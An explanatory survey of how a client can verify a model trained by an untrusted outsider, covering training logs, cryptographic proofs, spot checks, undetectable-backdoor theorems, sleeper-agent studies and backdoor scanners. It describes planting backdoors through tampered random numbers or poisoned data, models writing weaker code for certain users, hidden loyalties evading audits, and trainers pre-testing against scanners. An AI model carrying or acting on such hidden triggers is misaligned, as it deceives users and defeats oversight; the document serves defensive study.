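# Trusting outsourced model training when the trainer may be the adversary

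## What a client can and cannot check about weights it did not train

Most organisations lack the hardware and skills to train a large machine-learning model, so many pay a cloud platform, a fine-tuning service or a contractor to do it. The trainer takes the customer's data or instructions and returns the model's weights, a file of numbers that the customer must decide whether to rely on. A dishonest trainer can deliver a model that gives the same answers as an honest trainer's in every test the customer thinks to run. Researchers have proposed several ways to address this problem, including training logs, repeated runs, cryptographic proofs and tamper-resistant hardware.

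The client receives weights it will rely on from a trainer it has reason to treat as a possible attacker. A verifier, who may be the client, an auditor or the public, checks the trainer's claims. Because an auditor can also be mistaken or corrupt, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adds a judge to settle disputes between trainer and auditor. The judge has the resources to redo only a small part of the computation.

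### How a training run works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts with random weights from a random-number generator. The generator's starting number, called the seed, determines all of its output. The computer then takes a small batch of training examples, compares the model's outputs with the right answers, and works out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error. It then changes every weight slightly in that direction. This is one gradient step, and a training run consists of thousands or millions of them.

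For the simplest kind of model, a linear one, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *VeriML*, use a step that amounts to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{e_1 x_1 + e_2 x_2 + \dots + e_n x_n}{n}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_1$ to $x_n$ for the examples in the batch, $e_1$ to $e_n$ for the model's error on each (its output minus the right answer) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. An example the model gets exactly right adds nothing to the sum. The expression for the gradient is much longer for a large network, but the loop is the same.

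Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a change at step 500 affects the final weights. Trainers save checkpoints mainly so they can resume after a crash. Restarting a run exactly requires more than the saved weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also includes the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the current position in the data in each checkpoint, because leaving any of these out can change the rest of the run. In theory, the training specification, which consists of the data, model design, settings and seed, completely determines the final weights.

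### Why good test results are not enough

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use a bank as an example of the client's problem. The bank pays an outside provider to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank then tests the classifier on applications that it held back from training and counts the errors. This is a sound way to measure accuracy, and the provider would find it hard to cheat on this test.

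However, the test measures average performance on the kind of application the bank normally sees, so the bank learns almost nothing from it about very rare inputs. If the classifier misbehaves on one natural application in a billion, a test on 10,000 applications has about one chance in 100,000 of including such a case. The rarity of these errors doesn't protect the bank as it would if they were accidents, because the provider has built them in and holds a secret key for producing them. It can turn any application into one that the classifier approves by altering a few low-order digits of the loan amount. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine the provider selling this as a "profile-cleaning" service. Hidden behaviour of this kind, which someone with secret knowledge can trigger and which ordinary tests miss, is called a backdoor.

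Further testing helps only if the bank guesses what to test for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise describes testing language models for known behaviours as fairly straightforward, and assurance against unknown manipulation as harder. The bank can't count on inspecting the weights either. Goldwasser and colleagues, and more recently Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), proved that for some kinds of network even a full description of the model does not reveal the backdoor. Most of the methods below therefore gather evidence about how the trainer made the weights.

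### Four ways to cheat

The crudest way for a trainer to cheat is to do less work than agreed. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a server that claims 10,000 training steps but runs 1,000. The client sees a model of the right shape but cannot tell how much computation went into it.

A trainer can also substitute a cheaper model, for instance by fine-tuning a smaller base model than the client paid for. Substitution can also happen after training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a provider that claims to run the client's fine-tuned model but answers with the untouched base model or a compressed copy.

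Departing from the agreed data or settings is a broader category that includes changing the learning rate, adding examples the client never approved, and leaving out examples it did approve. Some of these departures are careless, and some lower quality enough for the client to notice.

The last way is to plant a backdoor. This usually involves unapproved data or altered steps too, but here the trainer wants the model to do well at its official task, so the evidence left behind is different. The training company itself need not be involved. *Trusting What You Cannot See* considers a single malicious employee who slips the backdoor into the training set and removes the evidence from the set after training.

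A trainer who cheats to save money has to cheat a lot, because skipping one step in 100,000 saves almost nothing. A saboteur will prefer to change as little as possible. Much of the older literature is about trainers who cheat for profit, and its reassuring numbers depend on that.

### What the client is buying

How much a verifier can establish depends on the contract. In one kind, the client supplies the whole specification (the training set, procedure, model design and settings) and pays the trainer only to execute it. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) covers this setting. There is then a right answer to compare the trainer's result with, so whether the trainer followed the specification is a well-defined question.

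That specification should include the random seed. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. They conclude that a verification scheme must also control the randomness. The verifier can supply it, the trainer can prove that it drew the numbers properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, can generate the numbers jointly.

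In the other kind of contract, the trainer also supplies the data and the expertise. This may well be the more common arrangement for clients who outsource because they do not know how to train a model. A perfect proof that the trainer followed its own recipe is worth much less here, because the trainer may have written the backdoor into the recipe. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it to future work. The audit by Xia and colleagues likewise does not cover harmful data that the trainer has openly declared. Somebody still has to vet the data, which a client without the expertise to choose a dataset often cannot do.

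### Commitments, proofs and signed statements

Most verification schemes rely on a commitment, which the trainer makes by giving the client a short fingerprint of a file before handing over the file itself. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which can take any amount of data as input. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches. When the file arrives, the client can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the file has not changed. For long runs, Srivastava and colleagues use a Merkle tree, in which the trainer fingerprints every checkpoint, then repeatedly fingerprints the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. If two parties' final fingerprints differ, they can work down the tree to find the first checkpoint where their runs differ. A commitment only prevents later edits and does not show that the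 record was true to begin with.

A zero-knowledge proof can let a client check that the training record is true. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For training, the statement would be that these weights result from running the declared procedure on the committed data. The trainer has to express the whole computation as arithmetic that the proof system can handle and then produce the proof, which takes far more computation than the training itself. Checking the proof usually takes little computation. The important property is soundness, the guarantee that a false claim passes the check only with a small, stated probability.

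Attestation relies on a signature instead of a mathematical proof. A chip uses a secret key inside the hardware to sign a statement of what code ran on what inputs, and the client checks the signature. The overhead is low, but as Peng and colleagues point out, the client must trust the hardware vendor and the platform. Security also depends on nobody having extracted the key. A later section covers the secure enclaves that make these statements possible.

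### Why two honest runs differ

A client cannot check a training run by paying for it twice and comparing the weights, because rounding can make the weights differ even when everyone is honest.

Computers hold most of the numbers in a training run in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by an AI company about running models (the arithmetic is the same in training), explains the effect with a format that keeps three digits. In that format 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250, since there is no room for the rest. Now add the three numbers 1230, 4 and 4:

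- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding 4 gives 1234 again, and the total is 1230.
- 1230 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1230 gives 1238, which rounds to 1240.

Real hardware keeps more digits, but its results still depend on the order of addition. In an example from Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The company also summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

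Training consists mostly of long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, split each sum among many small units, and different models of GPU split it differently, which can change the result. Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on the same GPU and got the same bits every time, but a verifier may not own the same type of GPU as the trainer. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version, the seed and the settings that force repeatable operations, and training still diverged between three types of NVIDIA GPU. Such runs can end with similar accuracy but quite different predictions. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a training run whose makers removed these differences, gives them as the reason published weights and a published recipe do not by themselves let outsiders verify a model.

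If a verifier repeats the training and gets different weights, that doesn't prove the trainer cheated, because rounding differences can also change the result. The verifier can accept small discrepancies, but then it must decide how small, and a dishonest trainer may be able to make harmful changes within that limit. Otherwise, it has to eliminate the rounding differences, which takes effort and slows training.

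### Spot checks, and the trainer who needs only one bad step

Even with the rounding problem solved, repeating a whole run doubles the bill. The usual economy is to check a random sample of steps. Suppose the verifier includes each step in its sample with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $k$ steps are bad. One bad step escapes with probability $1-p$, and all of them escape with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of catching the trainer is

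$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 5% and one bad step, the verifier has a 5% chance of checking that step. With ten bad steps, the chance of checking at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Xia and colleagues also calculate the chances when the verifier draws exactly 10 steps out of 200, and get 5.00% for one bad step and 40.85% for ten. The second figure is slightly above the formula's 40.1% because a draw of fixed size never checks fewer than 10 steps.

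Checking a sample of training steps works only under two conditions. The trainer must commit to its record of every step before the verifier draws the sample, since otherwise the trainer could do only the sampled steps honestly. The verifier must also be able to detect a bad step when it checks one, which the rounding problem makes difficult.

$k$ can be as small as one, even though a single altered step affects all the weights that come after it, because a later step that the trainer computes correctly from corrupted weights will pass a check of that step alone. A verifier who replays a longer stretch from an earlier checkpoint will catch any bad step inside it, but has to compute the extra steps.

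In VeriML, Zhao and colleagues assume a server that is "malicious but rational", meaning that it deviates only for economic benefit. A client can probably catch such a server by checking a few training steps. The server commits to a fingerprint of the model after every step, the client picks a few steps at random, and the server produces a zero-knowledge proof for each of them. If the server claims 100,000 steps but has run only 70,000, 10 checks expose it with a probability above 95%, and 14 checks with a probability above 99%. These probabilities depend on the proportion of steps that were faked and hardly at all on the length of the run. Zhao and colleagues recommend about 10 to 15 checks, reasoning that a server has to fake many steps to make a decent profit.

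If a saboteur corrupts one step in the same run of 100,000, 10 checks have a 0.01% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the client would have to check 95,000 steps. Jia and colleagues, who do assume a saboteur, report an equivalent result for their own method. They say that if one manipulated step is enough to plant a backdoor, the chance of detection equals the share of steps the client has replicated. They regard this as the worst case, since a model can lose a backdoor during later honest training unless the trainer keeps reinforcing it. The value of spot checks depends mostly on how many bad steps a working backdoor needs, which is an empirical question.

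*VeriDL* (Dong, Zhang and Wang, 2021) avoids sampling but checks only the last two rounds of training. It assumes that the client sets the configuration and rents only infrastructure, and that the server may stop early, through a fault or to save money. The server reports the model's error $E_1$ on the client's data at the end of training and its error $E_2$ after one further round, with a cryptographic proof that it computed both honestly. The verifier, who never sees the data, accepts if $|E_1 - E_2|$ is below an agreed threshold, which indicates that training has converged. This is a reasonable test for unfinished work, but it does not check how the weights got there, and a model with a backdoor can converge just as well as one without.

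### The public record

A brief search of news and research from 2025 and 2026 found no publicly known case of a contractor planting a backdoor in a client's model. This is weak evidence of safety, because a well-made backdoor passes the client's tests, and a client who discovered one might keep it quiet.

Discussions of this risk bring up several related cases. In the nullifAI incident, cited in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), attackers exploited a file format to put malicious code into model files on Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models. This was ordinary malware, which a safer file format prevents, but such a format does nothing about how a model behaves. PoisonGPT was a demonstration. Its creators uploaded to a public hub a model that inserted falsehoods, to show that they could. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security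 company AISLE, nevertheless mentions it as something that has already happened "in the wild". *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), which is also research and not a report of a crime, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

The most suggestive findings concern Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the request mentioned a US defence contractor. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton (2026), which has a commercial interest in the subject, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one, using prompts that posed as different kinds of user. According to Simis' *What's in America's Code?*, three of the Chinese models wrote significantly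 more vulnerable code for a US government user, and Qwen3-Coder wrote about 130% more. The 19% and 130% figures are too far apart to treat as one measurement. Neither is evidence of intent, and neither involves a trainer working for a client. The testers found the difference because they thought to vary who was asking, which illustrates the bank's difficulty.

### Four questions for every method

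For each method, the following sections cover exactly what a passed check certifies, what kind of trainer that guarantee holds against, whom the client must still trust, and what resources the check requires on models of what size.

A passed VeriML check certifies that the sampled training steps follow the agreed algorithm. It works against a trainer who fakes a large share of the run to save money. The client has to trust the handover as well as the cryptography, because Zhao and colleagues assume that a server which has done the work will not then deliver a different model, since it would not profit from doing so. For clients who doubt this, they suggest having the server prove the delivered model's accuracy on a small test set, but the bank's provider passes that test. Proving a single training step took 12 seconds, compared with just under half a second to compute it, on a network with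 two hidden layers of 128 neurons trained to read handwritten digits in batches of 32.

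## Undetectable backdoors: the limits of inspecting finished weights

A client who holds the weights can search the finished model for a backdoor instead of checking the training record. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that no practical search can succeed for some simple networks, and Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result in July 2026 for a class of deeper networks. Neither proof covers ordinary language models, and scanners have found many of the backdoors researchers planted in those models.

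### What "undetectable" means

Researchers used to call a backdoor undetectable if it got past the detectors of the day, which lasted until somebody built a better detector. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover detectors nobody has invented yet. They start from an honest training algorithm, which takes data and returns a classifier $h$ that answers +1 or −1 (approve or refuse, in the case of the bank's loans). A backdoor then consists of two more algorithms. The first replaces honest training and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

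$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x), \qquad \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest change to the input that the definition allows.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. A test $A$ is any algorithm that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right|$$

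A test that outputs 1 for every model flags all the backdoored models, but its advantage is zero because it also flags all the clean ones. Goldwasser and colleagues require that the advantage of every efficient test shrink faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$ as the security parameter $n$ grows. This requirement only describes behavior as $n$ gets large, so it gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

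The definition compares the delivered model with what honest training would have produced. If honest training gives accurate classifiers, the backdoored one must also be accurate, or a simple accuracy test would expose it.

How hard a backdoor is to detect also depends on what the client can see. With black-box access, the client can only submit inputs and read the answers, while white-box access lets it read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker kind of undetectability, for a client who sees only summary statistics such as the average error. The bank's accuracy test provides only this kind of information. A client who receives the weights has white-box access, so the white-box results matter most for outsourced training.

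Non-replicability is a separate property. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing any feasible number of altered inputs gives essentially no more help in making a new one than having the model alone. The definition uses this baseline because a model may have natural weaknesses that anyone could find. If customers had bought altered loan applications, for example, comparing them would give essentially no extra help in altering others. This protects the trainer's monopoly, but it also means that a bank that had collected some fraudulent applications could not use them to generate more for its own tests.

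### The 2022 theorems

The first theorem covers every training procedure. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), a trainer can plant a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Digital signatures need the same assumption, and few people doubt it. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even for a client who can read all the weights. Such a client may still notice something odd in the network, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the mechanism in this case.

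The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a well-known learning method in which the network's first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the layer after it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer using this method can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with all the weights and the training data.

That proof assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently in the worst case. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Roughly, one problem is to estimate the length of the shortest step between two grid points, and the other is to find a set of short steps in independent directions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. Anyone who built an efficient detector for the backdoor could use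 it to solve the lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block, assuming instead that finding a faint pattern in noisy data is hard.

Unlike the first kind, these white-box backdoors are replicable, meaning that someone who sees one altered input next to the original can alter any other input in the same way. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

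The theorem also undermines a guarantee of robustness that a careful client might ask for. Some training methods aim to produce robust classifiers, whose answers don't flip under any small change to the input. If a trainer can backdoor such a method undetectably, it can deliver a classifier in which every input has a small change that flips the answer, and no efficient test will distinguish it from a robust one. In Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, the backdoor still works when the trainer uses a robust method for the final layer.

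### An honest run with dishonest random numbers

A trainer can plant the white-box backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. The trainer can even show the client those numbers afterwards, because they pass every efficient test of randomness.

A verifier who uses the disclosed numbers to repeat the run exactly will get the delivered weights, backdoor included, and conclude that the trainer was honest. A cryptographic proof that the trainer performed every step correctly would fail in the same way unless it also covered the randomness.

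Goldwasser and colleagues describe three remedies. The simplest is for the verifier to supply the random numbers used in training. If the trainer draws its own, it needs a proof system that covers the sampling as well as the training. Servers that generate the numbers jointly would use a cryptographic coin-flipping protocol, which would suit a client and a trainer who don't trust each other to choose. All three remedies are useful only if something also checks the rest of the training run.

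### Further training and added noise

A client who can't detect a backdoor could try to disable it by training the model a little more, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail. Any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and at a similar size, so that it gives the same answer on every input but gradient descent cannot change it. This is an extreme case, and a client would presumably notice that the extra training had not changed any weights. But they also found that most natural versions of their first backdoor survive further training without this rewriting. It is not known whether the white-box backdoors can also survive further training.

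Experiments on language models are also discouraging. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave, made the behaviour harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialised form of adversarial training later removed such behaviour more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Further training may therefore help, but a client has no good way to confirm that it worked.

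The other remedy is to add noise to the inputs. Instead of running the model $h$ once on an input, the client runs it on many randomly perturbed copies and averages the answers. Call the averaged model $g$ and the size of the noise $\sigma$. If the outputs of $h$ lie between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for any two inputs $x$ and $y$

$$|g(x)-g(y)| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

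This requires no other assumption about $h$, which is important because an adversary built it. However, the client has to add a lot of noise. To guarantee that the trainer's alteration moves the output by no more than 0.25, $\sigma$ must be about 15 times the size of the alteration. Averaging over so much noise can make the model less accurate. Under some smoothness conditions on the task, the extra error is at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $L$ is how quickly the right answer changes with the input. The number of runs per answer doesn't depend on the size of the model, but it can be large. The paper's bound on this number implies about 106,000 runs for a client who wants to be 99% sure of getting within 0.01 of the true average.

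The more basic problem is that the client has to know roughly how large the trainer's alterations are. A trainer who knows the noise level $\sigma$ can plant a backdoor that uses alterations too large for that noise to stop, and adding enough noise to stop them may make the model useless on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues say the method should be used with caution and does not give absolute immunity.

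### Backdoors that unlimited computing power cannot find

The white-box backdoors of 2022 are hidden only from tests with limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues removed that limit for their class of networks. Because training involves random numbers, honest training and backdoored training each produce a probability distribution over possible weights. They measure the difference between these distributions by their total variation distance, $\varepsilon$. No test, however long it runs, can distinguish the two with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. They call a backdoor statistically undetectable if this distance shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

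Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor does the reverse of the bank's, letting the key holder change an input substantially while the model's output hardly changes. They suggest that an attacker could use such pairs of inputs to cause false negatives or plant false positives in sensitive systems. They also note that an honest trainer could reveal the key to prove that it had trained the model.

The theorem has three conditions:

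- The first layer is a matrix of normally distributed random numbers that training never changes, and it compresses the input from $n$ numbers to a smaller number $m$.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the pixel values of an image.

Under these conditions, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove two bounds:

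$$\varepsilon \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}, \qquad \text{strength} \gtrsim \frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}$$

The first bound limits how well anyone can detect the backdoor, and the second concerns how much power the key gives. Bogdanov and colleagues define strength as the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve with any two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference the key holder ever has to accept. A strength above 1 means that the key holder can always get a smaller difference than any efficient outsider can. The factor $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances.

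If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, for example, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1. Someone guessing whether a model is clean or backdoored, with both equally likely, would then be right at most about 55% of the time. The strength is around $10^{27}$ divided by $\beta$. More compression helps the trainer by lowering $\varepsilon$ and increasing the strength.

An advantage of 0.1 is still large by cryptographic standards. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a fast test can achieve an advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, so their first bound is close to the best possible. That bound also relies on no unproved assumption. Only the second bound depends on lattice problems being hard, so an efficient solution to those problems could let outsiders find similar pairs of inputs but would not make the backdoor easier to detect. The undetectability of the 2022 lattice-based backdoor, by contrast,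 does depend on those problems being hard.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in that earlier backdoor, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. The backdoor's strength is below 1, meaning that an outsider without the key can efficiently make more effective adversarial inputs than the key provides. The trainer therefore gains no advantage by planting it. The proof that the tampering is undetectable still holds, but the client's model would have been about as easy to attack without it. The 2026 result now better supports the case for controlling randomness, because the trainer again tampers only with the random numbers for the first layer and the key does provide an advantage.

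There is little practical evidence. Bogdanov and colleagues built a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network converts each picture into a list of numbers. A simple classifier can sort these lists with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The network's first layer compresses 784 numbers to 256. For these sizes, the formulas above give an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.57 and a strength well below 1, so the theorem guarantees very little for a network of this size. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the demonstration as a proof of concept and leave the exact distance to future work.

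In a separate test on a single layer that compressed 100 numbers to 10, the key produced an output difference of $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, while the best of three algorithms without the key got no lower than 0.03. This gap is far larger than the theorem predicts. The paper's explanation is that the backdoor was planted too strongly for the statistical guarantee to apply. The backdoor may still be undetectable to any efficient test, but nobody has proved that.

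### Which models the theorems cover

Only the first 2022 theorem applies to models in general, and it is mainly a warning to clients who test a model without reading its weights. The white-box theorems require a random layer that training does not change. In most neural networks, training changes the initial random weights, so Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and ask whether a backdoor planted in those initial weights could survive training.

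The 2026 theorem can apply to networks with many layers, but it excludes common designs. A typical image classifier narrows to perhaps ten outputs at the end, which violates the theorem's condition on distances. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on a network that doesn't classify images itself.

Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to some language models in 2024. As Bogdanov and colleagues explain, the 2024 result relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs that is still far too inefficient for practical use. Even the honest models in the theorem have to contain scrambled circuits, so a client who ordered an ordinary language model would have good reason to refuse one built this way.

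These theorems prove that a trainer who uses a particular method can hide a backdoor, not that all backdoors are undetectable. A trainer who uses a cruder method may leave traces. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can pick up the effects. Most planted backdoors in the language-model literature come from poisoned data, so scanners have traces to find. A scan that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a backdoor, since the trainer may have used a method the scanner can't detect.

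### Scanners for language models

Older scanners checked classifiers by taking each possible answer in turn and searching for a trigger that would force it. This is impractical for a language model, which generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a hidden response of seven tokens could be any of about $3 \times 10^{31}$ sequences.

*BAIT*, a scanner published by Shen, Cheng and colleagues in 2025, searches for a backdoor's hidden response instead of its trigger. A model trained on poisoned examples learns the response as a fixed sequence, and once it has the first token it tends to produce the rest whatever the prompt. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of 20 harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues in the same way after all of them. It needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights.

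Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six types of attack. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five older methods that they adapted for comparison. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. BAIT also came first in a language-model round of TrojAI, a long-running competition for backdoor scanners, with a perfect 1.00. However, BAIT mainly targets backdoors that always produce the same response, unlike one that makes a model quietly write worse code for certain customers.

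The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft also recovers the trigger. It exploits the tendency of sleeper agents to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from:

1. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Many of these are fragments of training data.
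2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and scores each piece by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and quite different from the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

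The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

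If these rates held, a clean scan would lower a client's estimate of the chance of a backdoor from 10% to a little over 1%. But the rates are for the type of backdoor tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the trainer planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and they found weaker signals when the backdoor made the model write insecure code instead of a fixed sentence. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context or that the trainer has made very exact.

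Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to avoid assuming anything about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They take a second, public model that they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger. The investigator then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks at where they disagree most.

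The method outputs a ranked list, which a person must then judge. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how close to the top it put the groups related to the backdoor. On eight planted backdoors, the simpler of their two measures of disagreement scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The lowest score was for a sleeper agent triggered by an arbitrary string, a kind of trigger the Microsoft scanner handles well. The reverse also holds to some extent, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence when they looked for memorised examples, as the Microsoft scanner does, in a backdoored model of their own.

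A client can rely on this method only if they trust whoever made the public model and the list of prompts contains something reasonably close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues met the second condition by specifying a few related groups themselves, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include them.

Investigators do better when they already know something about the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used models with known triggers, which made them switch from English to French or German, and separated prompts that contained a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly by looking at internal features. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the harmful behaviour and tried to reconstruct a trigger that depended on meaning, such as a statement about the current year. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow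 Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only converse with a model generally failed to uncover its planted loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured.

Shen and colleagues and Haselhorst and colleagues have both published their code, so a trainer who expects a scan can run the same scanners before delivery. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one way of training a model to evade their method, and it could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. This result is encouraging, but a real trainer could try many other approaches and deliver the model only once it had passed.

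## Proof-of-learning: a training log as evidence

Since a search of the finished weights can miss a backdoor, the client may ask for a log of the training run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed building this log from the checkpoints that trainers already save. The trainer hands over the log, and a verifier checks it by repeating parts of the run.

Proof-of-learning was designed for two other problems. In one, a thief steals a model and claims to have trained it, and the real owner settles the dispute by producing a log the thief doesn't have. In the other, a company splits a training job among many machines it doesn't control and wants to know that each did its share correctly. The second problem is close to outsourced training, but its attackers return wrong results to disrupt the job. Neither problem involves a trainer who does all the work and adds a backdoor.

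### What the trainer logs and what the verifier repeats

The log contains:

- the weights after every $k$ steps, where $k$ is the checkpoint interval
- a list of the examples in each batch
- a fingerprint of those examples
- the settings, such as the learning rate.

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it. Publishing the signature with a timestamp stops anyone else from copying the log and claiming to have had it first. The verifier, whom the scheme assumes to be honest, then works as follows:

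1. It checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, they must pass a statistical test for the distribution it declared. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a log of its own.
2. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), it measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the $Q$ largest moves.
3. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint $W_t$, checks the fingerprints of the data and repeats the $k$ training steps.
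4. It compares its own result $W'_{t+k}$ with the recorded weights $W_{t+k}$, and rejects the log unless

$$d(W'_{t+k},\,W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and $\delta$ is a tolerance for the rounding differences between honest runs. The tolerance must be larger than the error of any honest replay. It must also be much smaller than the distance between two models trained independently on the same data, or the check would accept an unrelated model.

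Jia and colleagues measured replay errors as fractions of that second distance. They trained two image classifiers, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Each run had 78,000 steps (200 epochs of 390 steps). On CIFAR-10, replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the entire run with the same starting weights and batches gave an error of about 0.96, so the result was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Software settings that force repeatable operations reduced this error to about 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The settings gave no such improvement for the larger network on CIFAR-100.

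The verifier replays short segments, each from a recorded checkpoint, because error accumulates during replay. Longer segments require less storage but need a larger tolerance. Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per epoch, which many trainers save anyway, still kept the error well below that of an unrelated model.

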